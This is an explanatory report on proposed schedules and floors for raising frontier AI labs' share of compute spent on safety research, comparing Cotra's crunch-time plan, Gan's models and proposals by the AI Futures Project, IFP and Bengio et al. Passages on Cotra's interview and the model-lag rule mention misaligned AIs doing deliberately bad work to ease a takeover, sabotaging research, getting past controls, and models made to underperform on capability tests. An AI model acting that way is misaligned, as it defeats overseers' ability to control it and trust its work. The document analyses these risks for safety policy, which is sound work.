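# Schedules that raise the safety share of AI research labor as capabilities approach danger

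## What a safety share is and how a schedule would raise it

A safety share is the fraction of an AI company's resources that goes to safety research, which is work meant to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm. This includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. A schedule is a rule, fixed in advance, for changing the safety share as the company's models become more capable. Proposals for such schedules concern the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

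The idea comes from the labs' own plans. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI strategy researcher Ajeya Cotra observed that all three of those companies expect to rely more on AI systems for safety work as the systems improve. But they give no figures for how much of that AI labor will go to safety. If a lab had the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers running on its chips, she guessed, perhaps 100 of them would work on safety. She thought the labs would have a much better chance if they were "stepping it up over time on some kind of schedule". Interest in the subject grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

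### Compute and the labor it buys

A lab's main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on regulating AI labs, divides compute into three uses. Some runs finished models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work, which the industry calls inference. Some goes to capability research, which means training stronger models and experimenting with better ways to train them. The rest goes to safety research, and while a chip is being used for one of these purposes, it is unavailable for the other two.

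Labs can move compute among different uses fairly freely. In the registration statement for its stock-market listing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The company does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them badly.

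Until recently, moving compute to safety research meant giving human safety researchers more chips for their experiments, and the number of researchers limited how many chips they could use well. That limit loosens once models can do research themselves. One sign of this change is the rise in scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

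AI research labor is the work a lab gets by running its models as researchers and engineers, and it is limited mainly by the compute the lab devotes to it. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for about 800 hours in all, using roughly $18,000 of compute, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. That is a little over $22 per agent-hour. The lab could have moved the same agents to a capability problem the next morning by changing their instructions and code access, whereas moving nine human researchers between fields takes much longer.

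But a lab can move the labor back to capability research just as fast, and models may not be equally good at safety and capability research. Cotra thinks much safety research is similar enough to ordinary machine-learning research for the skills to carry over, and says the researchers she knows who get big speedups from AI are safety researchers. She expects models to do worse the further the work is from machine learning, as with policy design or moral philosophy.

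### Five percent of what?

Gan's reference lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its safety share is therefore 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent (5/55) of research compute. Both figures are correct, so a safety share means little unless the lab states which total it is a share of.

The safety share changes again when calculated from other totals. Suppose 15 of the 55 research points go to running models as researchers, 3 of those 15 go to safety work, and the lab employs 1,000 human researchers, 150 of them on safety. These last numbers are invented but plausible.

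| Total | Safety's part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5 of 100 points | 5% |
| Research compute | 5 of 55 points | 9% |
| Human research staff | 150 of 1,000 people | 15% |
| AI research labor | 3 of 15 points | 20% |

Cotra would like labs to report how much of their human labor, internal AI inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) goes to safety and how much to capabilities, with separate figures for each of the three.

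How much a promised safety share means also depends on whether it is a share of research compute or of all compute. If the lab moved 35 percent of its total compute from capability research to customers and left safety's compute unchanged, safety's share of research compute would rise from 9 to 25 percent, but its share of all compute would still be 5 percent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which safety gets 25 percent of all compute and customers get 70 percent, which would leave safety with five sixths of research compute. Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research compute in one week in 2026, so safety's share of all the company's compute would be smaller.

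### A fixed share of a growing pool

A constant share of growing compute is a growing amount. If a lab starts with compute K₀ and doubles it every six months, then after t months a safety share s commands

s × K₀ × 2^(t/6).

If a lab's total compute quadruples each year, the compute behind a fixed 5 percent share doubles every six months with no change of policy. Gan uses this rate as an illustration and describes it as a fast case, though a real one. Anthropic's spending on compute rose nearly fourfold in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth this fast may not last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The leading labs can outgrow the world total for now by taking a larger share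 of it, but as that share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes.

A lab whose compute quadruples in a year can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety compute even if its safety share has fallen from 5 to 2.5 percent. Nobody has settled whether the amount or the share matters more. The amount matters more if safety research faces a roughly fixed list of problems, but the share is the better guide if every stronger model brings new problems, because safety work then has to keep up with capability work. Gan's baseline takes the second view. It assumes that learning depends on the share, so a constant 5 percent adds protection at a constant monthly rate regardless of how many chips the lab has. He treats the first view as one of several possibilities to test.

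### The milestones

Most proposals tie the rise to a capability level, often one of two milestones from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy scenarios. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. Since much of AI research is software engineering, it would speed up the development of its successors. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group gives 1.5 years as an example of the time between the two at full speed, while forecasts that Gan cites have a median between 9 and 18 months. Cotra uses nearly the same term, which she credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but defines it slightly more narrowly as AI that beats any human expert at tasks a person could do remotely from a computer. She expects it in the early 2030s.

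Crunch time is the period when AI can greatly speed up research but is not yet beyond human control. It may not match the interval between the two milestones, since useful help and serious danger could each arrive earlier or later. Cotra worries that by default it might last only about twelve months. A schedule needs this period to exist and to last long enough for people to notice it, and she puts the minimum at roughly six months to a year. If an AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, the schedule would have no time to work. A schedule would also do little good if AI became extremely good at improving AI before it became good at anything else.

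### What goes into a schedule

A schedule is a kind of if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards or limits will apply. Labs already make such promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attaches stricter security and deployment safeguards to higher levels of risk, and the Claude 4 models of May 2025 were the first to require its Level 3, as Contrary Research, an investor-run research site, notes. Those safeguards cover how the company protects and releases a model, while a schedule would cover how it uses its chips and researchers. IFP describes pacing in the same if-then form, with resources moving either to spreading existing AI more widely or to making further automation safer once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk.

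A complete schedule needs five parts.

- The starting share, with the total it refers to. The AI Futures Project would start at around 5 percent of all compute, low enough that it would not matter much if a lab in fact spent every bit of it on capabilities.
- The trigger, which is the measured event or level that changes the share. It could be a milestone such as the Automated Coder or a score on an index of capabilities. A calendar date is simpler to check, but it would come at the wrong moment if progress ran faster or slower than people expected.
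- The size and speed of the rise. Cotra doubts that a large corporation can do anything very abruptly, and hopes for a smooth increase in the internal compute that labs spend on safety, so that the last jump is small.
- The source of the compute. If it comes from customers, they get less service, and new capabilities arrive on the dates they would have arrived anyway. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later.
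- The end condition. In Gan's model the danger ends with top-expert-dominating AI and safety goes back to its old 5 percent, which is an assumption made to keep the model tractable. A regulator could instead keep the higher share until outside assessors judged the risk acceptable.

### Three shapes

A flat schedule keeps the same share throughout. A single-step schedule holds one share until the trigger and another after it. A gradual schedule raises the share over a period, or by a little at each of several milestones. Gan compares three similar kinds of rule, which he calls constant shares, two-stage rules and segment rules; segment rules can change the share at six or twelve capability levels. A step can also lower the share, and under some of Gan's assumptions the best two-stage rule does so, which means that raising the share needs a separate justification.

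The schedules can be compared using Gan's reference lab, which has 100 units of compute on the day an outside auditor confirms that it has an Automated Coder. Its compute doubles every six months, and safety research has had 5 percent of the total until that day. The flat schedule keeps the share at 5 percent, the single step raises it to 25 percent at once, and the gradual schedule raises it evenly to 25 percent over twelve months. The extra compute comes from capability research, whose share falls from 50 to 30 percent, and the higher safety share lasts until top-expert-dominating AI arrives. The table gives the units of compute that safety research has under each schedule.

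| Months after the trigger | All compute | Flat | Single step | Gradual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 200 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 12 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 18 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 200 |

Over the first year, the gradual schedule provides about 70 percent as much safety compute as the single step. The single step cuts capability researchers' compute overnight from 50 units to 30, and growth takes more than four months to bring it back to 50. Under the gradual schedule their compute never drops. They have 50 units at the trigger, 80 after six months and 120 after twelve, when a lab at full speed would have had 200. A manager would probably find the gradual schedule much easier to carry out.

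Gan also models the delay, assuming that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 30 percent would then work at about 77 percent of the pace it would otherwise have at the same date and capability level. It would reach top-expert-dominating AI in month 18 at full speed, in about month 21 with the single step, and a little after month 20 with the gradual rise. If the compute came from customers instead, the date would stay at month 18 and the customers' share would fall from 45 to 25 percent. Under the single step, customers would regain their old amount of compute in about five months.

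These figures depend heavily on the growth rate. If compute doubled once a year, capability researchers would need nearly nine months to recover from the single step. The trigger's timing also matters. If the auditor confirmed the Automated Coder six months late, a third of the eighteen months would have passed, but the single-step schedule would lose only about a quarter of its first-year safety compute, because most of the year's chips arrive in the second half.

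## The argument for concentrating safety research just before danger

A schedule that keeps the safety share low and raises it late makes sense only if late safety research is worth more than early safety research. Proponents usually argue that AI systems will soon do far more research than people can, so most of the labor available for AI safety does not exist yet. They also argue that experiments on almost dangerous models teach researchers more than experiments on weak ones. They conclude that most of the useful safety work will happen in the last stretch before danger, and that labs should raise the safety share when that stretch begins.

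A team of 150 human safety researchers contributes 750 researcher-years over five years. If their lab then runs AIs equivalent to 100,000 researchers for one year, devoting 5 percent of that labor to safety adds 5,000 researcher-years, and devoting 25 percent adds 25,000. But if only 100 of the AI researchers work on safety, as Cotra guessed, they add 100 researcher-years, fewer than the 150 the human team contributes that year. Whether most safety work happens late therefore depends partly on what share the labs choose. Anyone who justifies a low share today by forecasting that most safety work will happen late is relying on the labs to choose a high enough share then.

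Those totals may also overstate what the AI labor is worth. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), an essay on the economics of AI research, compares an agent looking for improvements to an algorithm with a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, so that sending it round again yields little. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional human work, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. Newer models can probably find improvements that would take people longer, and safety research may offer more separate problems to work on than algorithm tuning does. Still, 5,000 researcher-years from copies of one model could be worth much less than 5,000 from people who think differently from one another.

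The argument about experiments is that they will be more informative near danger, because the systems safety researchers worry about most do not exist yet. To study whether a very capable model would sabotage its overseers, a researcher today has to build a stand-in from a weaker model and hope that the result carries over. Once a nearly dangerous model exists, researchers can test that model under the actual plan for using it. Stand-ins can even do harm if people take the results too literally and approach the real problem with confident but wrong ideas.

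Even if both claims hold, the share need not rise, because a constant share of a growing pool already gives safety far more labor late than early. A higher share is justified only if safety work gains value relative to capability research and serving paying customers as danger nears. A lab also can't save unused chip-hours for later, so a low early share helps later safety work only if the lab uses those chips to earn money or build better research models. Building better models also brings the danger closer.

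### From "final crunch time" to Cotra's plan

The argument is older than AI systems that can do research. In *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tyre (2021) considered what would follow if most alignment work took place in the last few years before the deadline. Tyre concluded that people working in 2021 should mostly equip whoever would be working in those years, whether themselves or their successors. Tyre used "final crunch time" to mean a last stretch of a few months to a few years.

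The idea then became common among people working on AI risk. *Slowing AI*, a set of notes on delaying dangerous AI, reports that people often say time is worth more shortly before critical models are deployed. It leaves open why time would be more valuable near the end, and how time gained now trades off against time gained later. One possible reason is that the model that needs aligning exists by then, so a lab can spend the extra time working on it directly.

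Cotra's version of the argument focuses on AI labor. She gave it in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025, when she was a senior adviser at the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The period she has in mind runs from when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading lab to when there is a superintelligence that nobody can control. She would much rather the world took ten years or longer over this transition than the default twelve months.

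During the window she would redirect as much AI labor as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. Alignment comes first, because everything else depends on AIs that are honest and do what people ask. She would also have AIs find and patch flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers do, detect new pathogens and develop treatments, and help people reason together and negotiate, for example in talks between the US and China. This covers much more than safety research in the usual sense, so a lab that counted vaccine design toward its safety share could report a large rise without putting any more labor into alignment.

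Wiblin asked why anyone should wait for crunch time to use AI help, since it is useful as soon as it works. Cotra largely agreed, telling 80,000 Hours that nobody should put off all the work until then. She singles out crunch time because the deadline is short, and because AIs that are good at AI research could then train other AIs in skills they lack, such as biodefence or moral philosophy. An auditor might well count that training as capability research.

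Wiblin also suggested that alignment was the worst job to give an AI that nobody trusts. Cotra replied that the trust problem applies to the whole plan, because a misaligned AI would have the same reason to do bad work on biodefence or on tools that help people think clearly, since both would make it harder for the AI to take over. Checking everything the AIs produce would slow the work down, but not checking it might give them the power to take control. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from a model even if it is misaligned, will suffice for early systems.

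She thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that labs, which haven't committed to a figure, don't redirect much labor because competitive pressure will be strongest just when they need to do it. The plan could also fail because misaligned AIs get past the controls and help only with capability research. Wiblin raised the possibility that a lab might spend most of a short window debating what to do.

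Her thinking about her employer at the time comes closer to a schedule. More than 80 percent of the foundation's grant money then paid people's salaries, and she expected that within a few years most of it might go to running AIs. She wanted the foundation to track the share spent on AIs and whether it was rising in line with AI capabilities. If crunch time were six years away, the foundation could check each year whether it was on course.

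### How the cost of safety changes with capability

In *Safety tax functions* (October 2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason for the share itself to rise. He defines the "safety tax" as the amount developers must invest in safety to stay safe. He notes that people describe AI safety in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. Some talk about solving alignment, after which developers can stop investing in it, while others talk about a tax that takes a constant fraction of resources forever. Both are special cases of a tax that can vary with a technology's capability level. If alignment can be solved, the tax falls to zero beyond some level, and in the other case it stays flat.

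Days later, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in his newsletter, *Strange Cities*. The amount of effective safety work depends on how much a lab spends and how well AI automates that kind of work. The tax rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and falls if the reverse is true.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a lab uses one unit of compute on safety research for every ten on capability research, or about 9 percent of its research compute. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research three times as productive. To keep safety results in the same proportion to capability results, the lab now needs to use one unit on safety for every three on capabilities, or 25 percent. If AI instead made safety research ten times as productive and capability research three times as productive, the lab would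 need only about 3 percent.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent), because they would struggle to build an independent power base or to gather enough compute to run a rival lab in secret. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, he thinks researchers will probably have worked out much of how to align it, in theory and in practice. Between these levels, AI might automate some fields of research far better than others. Capability research could pull ahead because its results are easier to score, and because judging which directions are safe may take a kind of philosophical skill that AIs acquire later. He acknowledges that uneven automation could instead favour safety, but thinks the period would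 still be dangerous because nobody could rule out that it would favour capabilities. He is not very confident in this account.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, a schedule should keep the safety share high for longer than Gan's model does. Top-expert-dominating AI is already at least mildly superintelligent, so a lab that cut safety back to 5 percent at that milestone might do so when the safety tax is near its peak. He advises preparing politically now, so that companies and governments can coordinate on accepting a high tax when it is needed.

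### The case for starting early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on reducing existential risk in general. He gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He found it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

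Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Early changes of direction and lasting skills bring benefits for longer, and early money and recruits can bring in more of both. Ord thought that labor spent on growth or better direction in 2014 could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same labor later. By those figures, two hours spent on different kinds of work on the same day could differ in value by a factor of a hundred.

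His case for waiting depended on the danger being decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Cotra expects top-expert-dominating AI much sooner, in the early 2030s. Researchers now study models that may be only a few generations from the dangerous ones, so they run much less risk of working on the wrong problem than they did in 2014. The remaining, narrower case for waiting is that the last generation or two will differ from the current one in ways that matter.

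Ord also acknowledged that some research has to come early because it guides later work. A lab that learns this year that a monitoring method fails can assign thousands of agents to a better one next year. Otherwise, it might discover the failure during crunch time, after the agents have spent weeks building on the method.

He was least sure about what he called serial depth, meaning work whose stages must come one after another, like the floors of a skyscraper. His examples from business suggested a time scale of a couple of years at most. That hardly matters when the danger is decades away, but it is longer than Cotra's whole window. Cotra makes a similar point about theory. A hard problem may need three or four insights in a row, and even a hundred AIs working in parallel have to find each one before they can look for the next. If a solution takes four insights and each takes four months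 however many agents are looking, the project lasts sixteen months. A lab with a twelve-month window would need the first insight before the window opened. Agents that think faster would shorten each stage, but they couldn't speed up an experiment that has to run for a month.

Some work outside research, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty, also takes time that more compute can't shorten.

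### Do human and AI work add or multiply?

Whether early human effort still matters once AI labor is plentiful depends on how the two combine. A short 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two simple models. In the additive model, total progress is the sum of human research effort and AI research labor (R = H + A). People and AIs each do part of the research needed to solve alignment, and early human work adds little to the total once A is very large. In the multiplicative model, progress is the product of the two (R = H × A). People become managers who direct and judge what the AIs produce, so the better they understand the subject, the more each unit of AI labor achieves.

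Economists have a standard formula that covers both cases and others besides:

R = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two add. As ρ approaches zero the formula becomes √(H × A), so the two multiply, with diminishing returns to each. When ρ is negative, the scarcer kind of work limits the total. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how far AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, its productivity at them, and the strength of such bottlenecks.

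Suppose H and A both start at 1 and AI labor then grows a thousandfold. The table shows the resulting progress and how much further it would grow if the lab had twice as much human effort or five times as much AI labor. Raising safety's share of AI research labor from 5 to 25 percent gives safety five times as much AI labor.

| How the work combines | Progress after AI labor grows 1,000-fold | Human effort doubles | AI labor grows fivefold |
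|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (ρ = 1) | 500 | × 1.001 | × 5.0 |
| Multiplicative (ρ near 0) | 32 | × 1.4 | × 2.2 |
| Strong bottleneck (ρ = −1) | 2 | × 2.0 | × 1.001 |

In the additive case, nearly all the safety progress comes from the late rise in the share and almost none from early human work, as the strong form of the crunch-time argument requires. With a strong bottleneck, the late rise contributes almost nothing unless people have done the early work. In the multiplicative case, early human work and the late rise each make the other more valuable, so a lab that believes this case holds has reason to train human safety researchers now and still raise the share later.

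Commenters on the post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disagreed about what the human bottleneck would be. One doubted that supervising the AIs would hold back research for long, and expected the limit to be that labs could not safely use their strongest models. On that view, people should work now on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs on work that people cannot easily check. The objection was that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe that oversight is supposed to keep low, since expert estimates of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 percent. The defender of oversight answered that experts would disagree much less about a particular model, already tested, under a particular plan for using it.

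Another participant found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because they could then recognise wrong answers. This is one person's experience from 2025, but it matches what the multiplicative model predicts.

### Which evidence would settle it

Measurements could help resolve much of this disagreement, and some don't require dangerous models. To learn whether AI speeds up safety research less than capability research, a lab could give the same agents matched projects of both kinds and compare how much time they save. To learn how far results from weak models carry over to stronger ones, researchers could rerun older safety experiments on current models and count how many conclusions still hold. If most conclusions fail after two or three generations of models, the case for waiting gets stronger.

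Testing whether AI labor adds to human labor or multiplies it calls for a trial that varies the people as well as the AIs. METR has compared how fast software developers finish tasks with and without AI, and in a study that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, the AI slowed them down, a result she did not expect to last. A similar trial could assign experienced and inexperienced safety researchers to direct identical teams of agents. Equally good work from both groups would favor the additive model, while a gap that grew with team size would favor the multiplicative one. The trial would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, since the answer may change as the agents need less direction.

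Nobody can observe the length of the window or the peak of the safety tax in advance. Cotra regards faster progress inside the labs as the clearest sign that the window has opened, but also a very late one, and outsiders would see it only if the labs reported it. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come with systems more capable than any that anyone could study when he wrote. For now, estimates of both are forecasts, which is a reason to prefer a schedule that still works if they are wrong by a year or so.

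Economic models that try to find the best timing need assumptions about all of these points. They also need a value for how much delay or lost service a given reduction in risk is worth, which experiments cannot supply. Two people who agreed on every measurement could still want different safety shares if one gave more weight to patients waiting for a medicine that faster AI might help find.

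## The proposals as written: floors, thresholds and reallocation rules

Cotra described a schedule only in general terms. The AI Futures Project gave specific numbers for one in August 2026, about a week after the open letter on pacing appeared. The group's previous plan was an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Its August post covers what the US could do alone, and the group calls these ideas tentative because it had spent only about a week on them.

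The post offers four options, starting with the simplest. The government could pause capability research for a while, set minimum shares for how labs use their compute, restrict which models may do AI research, or cap the risk each lab may take. The group recommends choosing either the minimum shares or the restriction on models, but not both.

### The two floors

A compute floor is a minimum share of a lab's compute that must go to a given use. In the group's example, two floors take effect once companies reach the Automated Coder. A lab would then have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The temporary pause is an extreme version of the same rule, because a customer floor of 100 percent leaves no compute for training.

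Gan's reference lab, which spends 50% of its compute on capabilities, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, would have to move to 5%, 25% and 70%. Its capability researchers would lose nine tenths of their compute on the day the floors took effect. Even if the lab's compute doubled every six months, they would need about twenty months to return to their original amount. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, top-expert-dominating AI would arrive in about month 33 instead of month 18.

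The AI Futures Project expects a shorter delay than that arithmetic implies, because some safety research also improves capabilities. It assumes this spillover would be equivalent to another 5 percent of compute for capability research. Including it in the same calculation brings the date forward to about month 28.

Either floor could slow capabilities if the government set it high enough. The group combines them so that labs keep earning money while safety research gets more compute. But a lab could use its customer floor for capability research by buying training data that an outside company generated with the lab's models, or by training on records of what customers did. The group would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with as much access as a privileged employee would check that the customers were real, though the group thinks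 whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

### Publication instead of a ruling on what counts as safety

A safety floor usually requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. This is hard because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a regulator will always know less about a project than the lab running it. So auditors would mainly check that the lab had published the work.

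Suppose four labs of equal size compete, and one uses a tenth of its compute to find a training method that cuts costs by a fifth. If it keeps the method secret, it gains an advantage over the others. If it has to publish the method, all four labs save a fifth, but only the lab that found it spent compute on the search. A lab that must publish therefore has little reason to hide capability research inside its safety floor.

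The deterrent is weaker for a lab with much more compute than its rivals, because that lab can get more out of the same published method. Publication also helps labs abroad. The group recommends publishing all AI research under an international deal, but thinks it less desirable for the US to do so alone.

Requiring safety teams to release all their code could also make their research worse. They might avoid experimenting on the lab's newest models, since the code could reveal how the lab built them. The group suggests that labs publish all results and, by default, all code, with exceptions agreed beforehand for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the lab disclosed any capability progress. A lab could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside AI safety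 nonprofits.

These rules discourage cheating but do not reward good research. A lab could fill its quota with easy, repetitive experiments, though outsiders could see that it had. The group considers another version, in which labs keep their safety research private, competitive with its own. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using the findings in its best models, which are judgments that publication was meant to avoid. The floor would change with the estimated gain.

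### Starting at 5 percent

The safety floor would start at about 5 percent because the details of the publishing rules are untested. Officials would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. The size of the floor therefore depends on whether the rules work as well as on how capable the models are.

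These two conditions might not be met at the same time. The group members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. If it arrived in 2027, the government might have to choose between a large floor it had never tried and a small one that did little. The group therefore wants the government and companies to pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now. It sees the temporary pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

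Once the floors were in force, the government would adjust them based on measured capabilities. It might use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, along with private tests. Auditors would also see results for models that the lab had not released. The AI Futures Project expects some labs to be tempted to make their models score badly on purpose, but thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks.

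The group does not say how fast the score should be allowed to rise, or how far the floors should move if it rises faster. The floors also have little room to move. With 70 percent of compute reserved for customers and 25 percent for safety, only 5 percent is left for capability research. Once a government had taken that away, it could slow AI further only by lowering the safety share and giving that compute to customers, because safety research also improves capabilities.

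### The nine-month lag

As an alternative to the floors, the group proposes leaving compute allocation unchanged and letting labs use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, the models doing the research could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest models could. If it doubled every two months, the fraction would be about one twenty-third. The rule would therefore slow progress more the faster models improve. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule for this reason, since they would expect it to have little effect.

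In the group's model, progress under the lag is faster than under the floors at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. The lag would also delay the point at which an AI model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Because companies could sell a model before they were allowed to use it for research, the public would probably see new capabilities before those capabilities sped up AI development.

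But a plain lag would also take the newest models away from safety researchers, which is the opposite of what Cotra wants in crunch time. The group would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. One way to define the exemption would be to allow AI-assisted safety research only within a published safety floor. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised two more problems. Labs could build stronger models for months with no real-world feedback on whether they were aligned, and it would be hard to say when a model had finished training.

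### The Institute for Progress and its reallocation rule

In the same month, the Institute for Progress published its own report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which explains how its if-then version of pacing would work. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers and building new applications, to making models safer, or to helping society withstand the effects of AI, for example by using AI to patch insecure software.

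A lab could follow this rule by moving all the affected compute to paying customers, without adding any to safety research. That fits the aim of the Institute for Progress, which wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and thinks paced research could still advance much faster than research does today. It also argues that better defenses would raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary.

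The institute leaves the numbers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would write guidelines covering risk thresholds, if-then commitments and how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and compute while keeping AI companies commercially viable.

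The possible thresholds are only illustrations. One is an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system such as RSA. Another is an AI designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercial equipment. A third is a series of incidents with misaligned models that together cause a set amount of harm. A threshold could also be a rate of model improvement.

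Even a clear breach would not automatically move any compute. It would trigger "consideration of efforts to reallocate resources", and the guidelines would not have to be followed to the letter. The institute does not think current automation justifies using them. It offers no safety share, binding enforcement or rule for when resources may move back. It wants to avoid a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, which may explain some of these gaps.

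Outsiders would struggle to check whether a lab had moved resources to safety. The institute wants labs to publish how they divide their compute, but would not require this by law. Its suggested categories are several kinds of training, other research and serving customers, with no separate category for safety.

### A flat third

An older proposal set a minimum level of safety spending, with no trigger tied to capabilities. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

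The share would apply immediately and would not rise as models improved. It is a share of research spending, so it cannot be compared directly with 25 percent of all compute. If Gan's reference lab spent a third of its research compute on safety, safety would get about 18 of every 100 units of the lab's total compute, and capability research would get twice as much. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, safety would get five times as much as capability research.

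Bengio and colleagues also count as safety some work that others might leave out, such as reducing bias and representing the values of more people. They do not say which activities should lose money to fund the increase.

| Proposal | Trigger | Share | Source of the compute | Who enforces it | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, floors | Automated Coder, after a pilot | 25% of all compute to published safety research; 70% to customers | Capability research | US government, using outside auditors | None fixed; the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it |
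| AI Futures Project, model lag | Not fixed | None | No compute moves | US government, using auditors who check what models are doing | None fixed |
| Institute for Progress | Risk thresholds for CAISI to set | Not stated | The riskiest automated research | Nobody; guidelines and incentives | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | None; applies immediately | At least a third of AI research budgets | Not stated | Nobody; a public appeal | None |

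The missing end conditions matter because a lab that accepts a floor will want to know how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project's cap on risk comes closest to answering that question. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a lab's work in the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the lab would have to stay below a limit. It could go faster whenever it showed that doing so was safe. The group's example limit is about 1 percent per month for each of three labs. Over eighteen months that adds up to about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with the 75 percent the group assumes for a race at full speed. The group considers the cap its best option in principle, but expects it to need more preparation and to depend on assessors whom labs will try to influence.

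### Fixing inputs or fixing safeguards

Most existing if-then commitments concern safeguards rather than budgets. Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies it compared set thresholds for model capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, self-replicating without human help or automating AI research.

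Some proposed laws take the same approach. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and allow regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. None of these provisions affects how a developer divides its compute.

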